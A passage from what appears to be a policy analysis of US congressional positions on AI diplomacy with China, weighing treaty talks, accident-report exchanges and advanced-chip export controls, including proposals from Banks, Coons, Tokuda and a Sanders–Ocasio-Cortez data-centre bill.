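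Supporters of a treaty answer that nobody will work out acceptable inspections without talking about them first. They are right, and this is a reason to start technical talks well before anyone is ready to sign. But the talks may not succeed, and until they do, Banks's approach has a large practical advantage because it needs no inspectors.

### Chip controls and talks together

In the same week of May 2026, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, argued against letting China have Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, and signed the Foreign Relations Democrats' statement in favour of dialogue. A year earlier, two months after asking about loss of control, Tokuda had cosponsored a bill by Krishnamoorthi and Ami Bera that would require congressional review of advanced chip exports to China, as New India Abroad's *Krishnamoorthi, Bera call for congressional review on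 AI chip exports to China* (2025) reported.

Banks's test shows most clearly why the two positions are compatible. Suppose Chinese negotiators offered to report serious AI accidents if the United States sold them 100,000 H200 chips. Banks could refuse the sale because the chips would help Chinese developers even if Beijing never reported anything. He could still propose that both countries exchange accident reports. He already asks in his letter which incidents American companies should have to report to their own government, and those reports would be useful to Washington even if Beijing rejected the exchange.

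Using the controls as leverage is harder. Clark thought they strengthened the American bargaining position, but they can win Chinese concessions only if American negotiators are prepared to loosen them. Many members who support the controls, including Schumer, do not want to negotiate over chips. Even if the controls are not negotiable, they may still help by keeping the United States ahead, which could make Beijing more interested in rules. It could also make Beijing suspect that the rules were meant to keep China behind.

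Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's data-centre bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to any country without laws that protect workers and guard against AI's dangers, including threats to humanity's existence. China could in principle get chips by passing such laws. American officials would then have to judge whether Beijing was enforcing them, the kind of checking on promises that Banks's test was meant to avoid.
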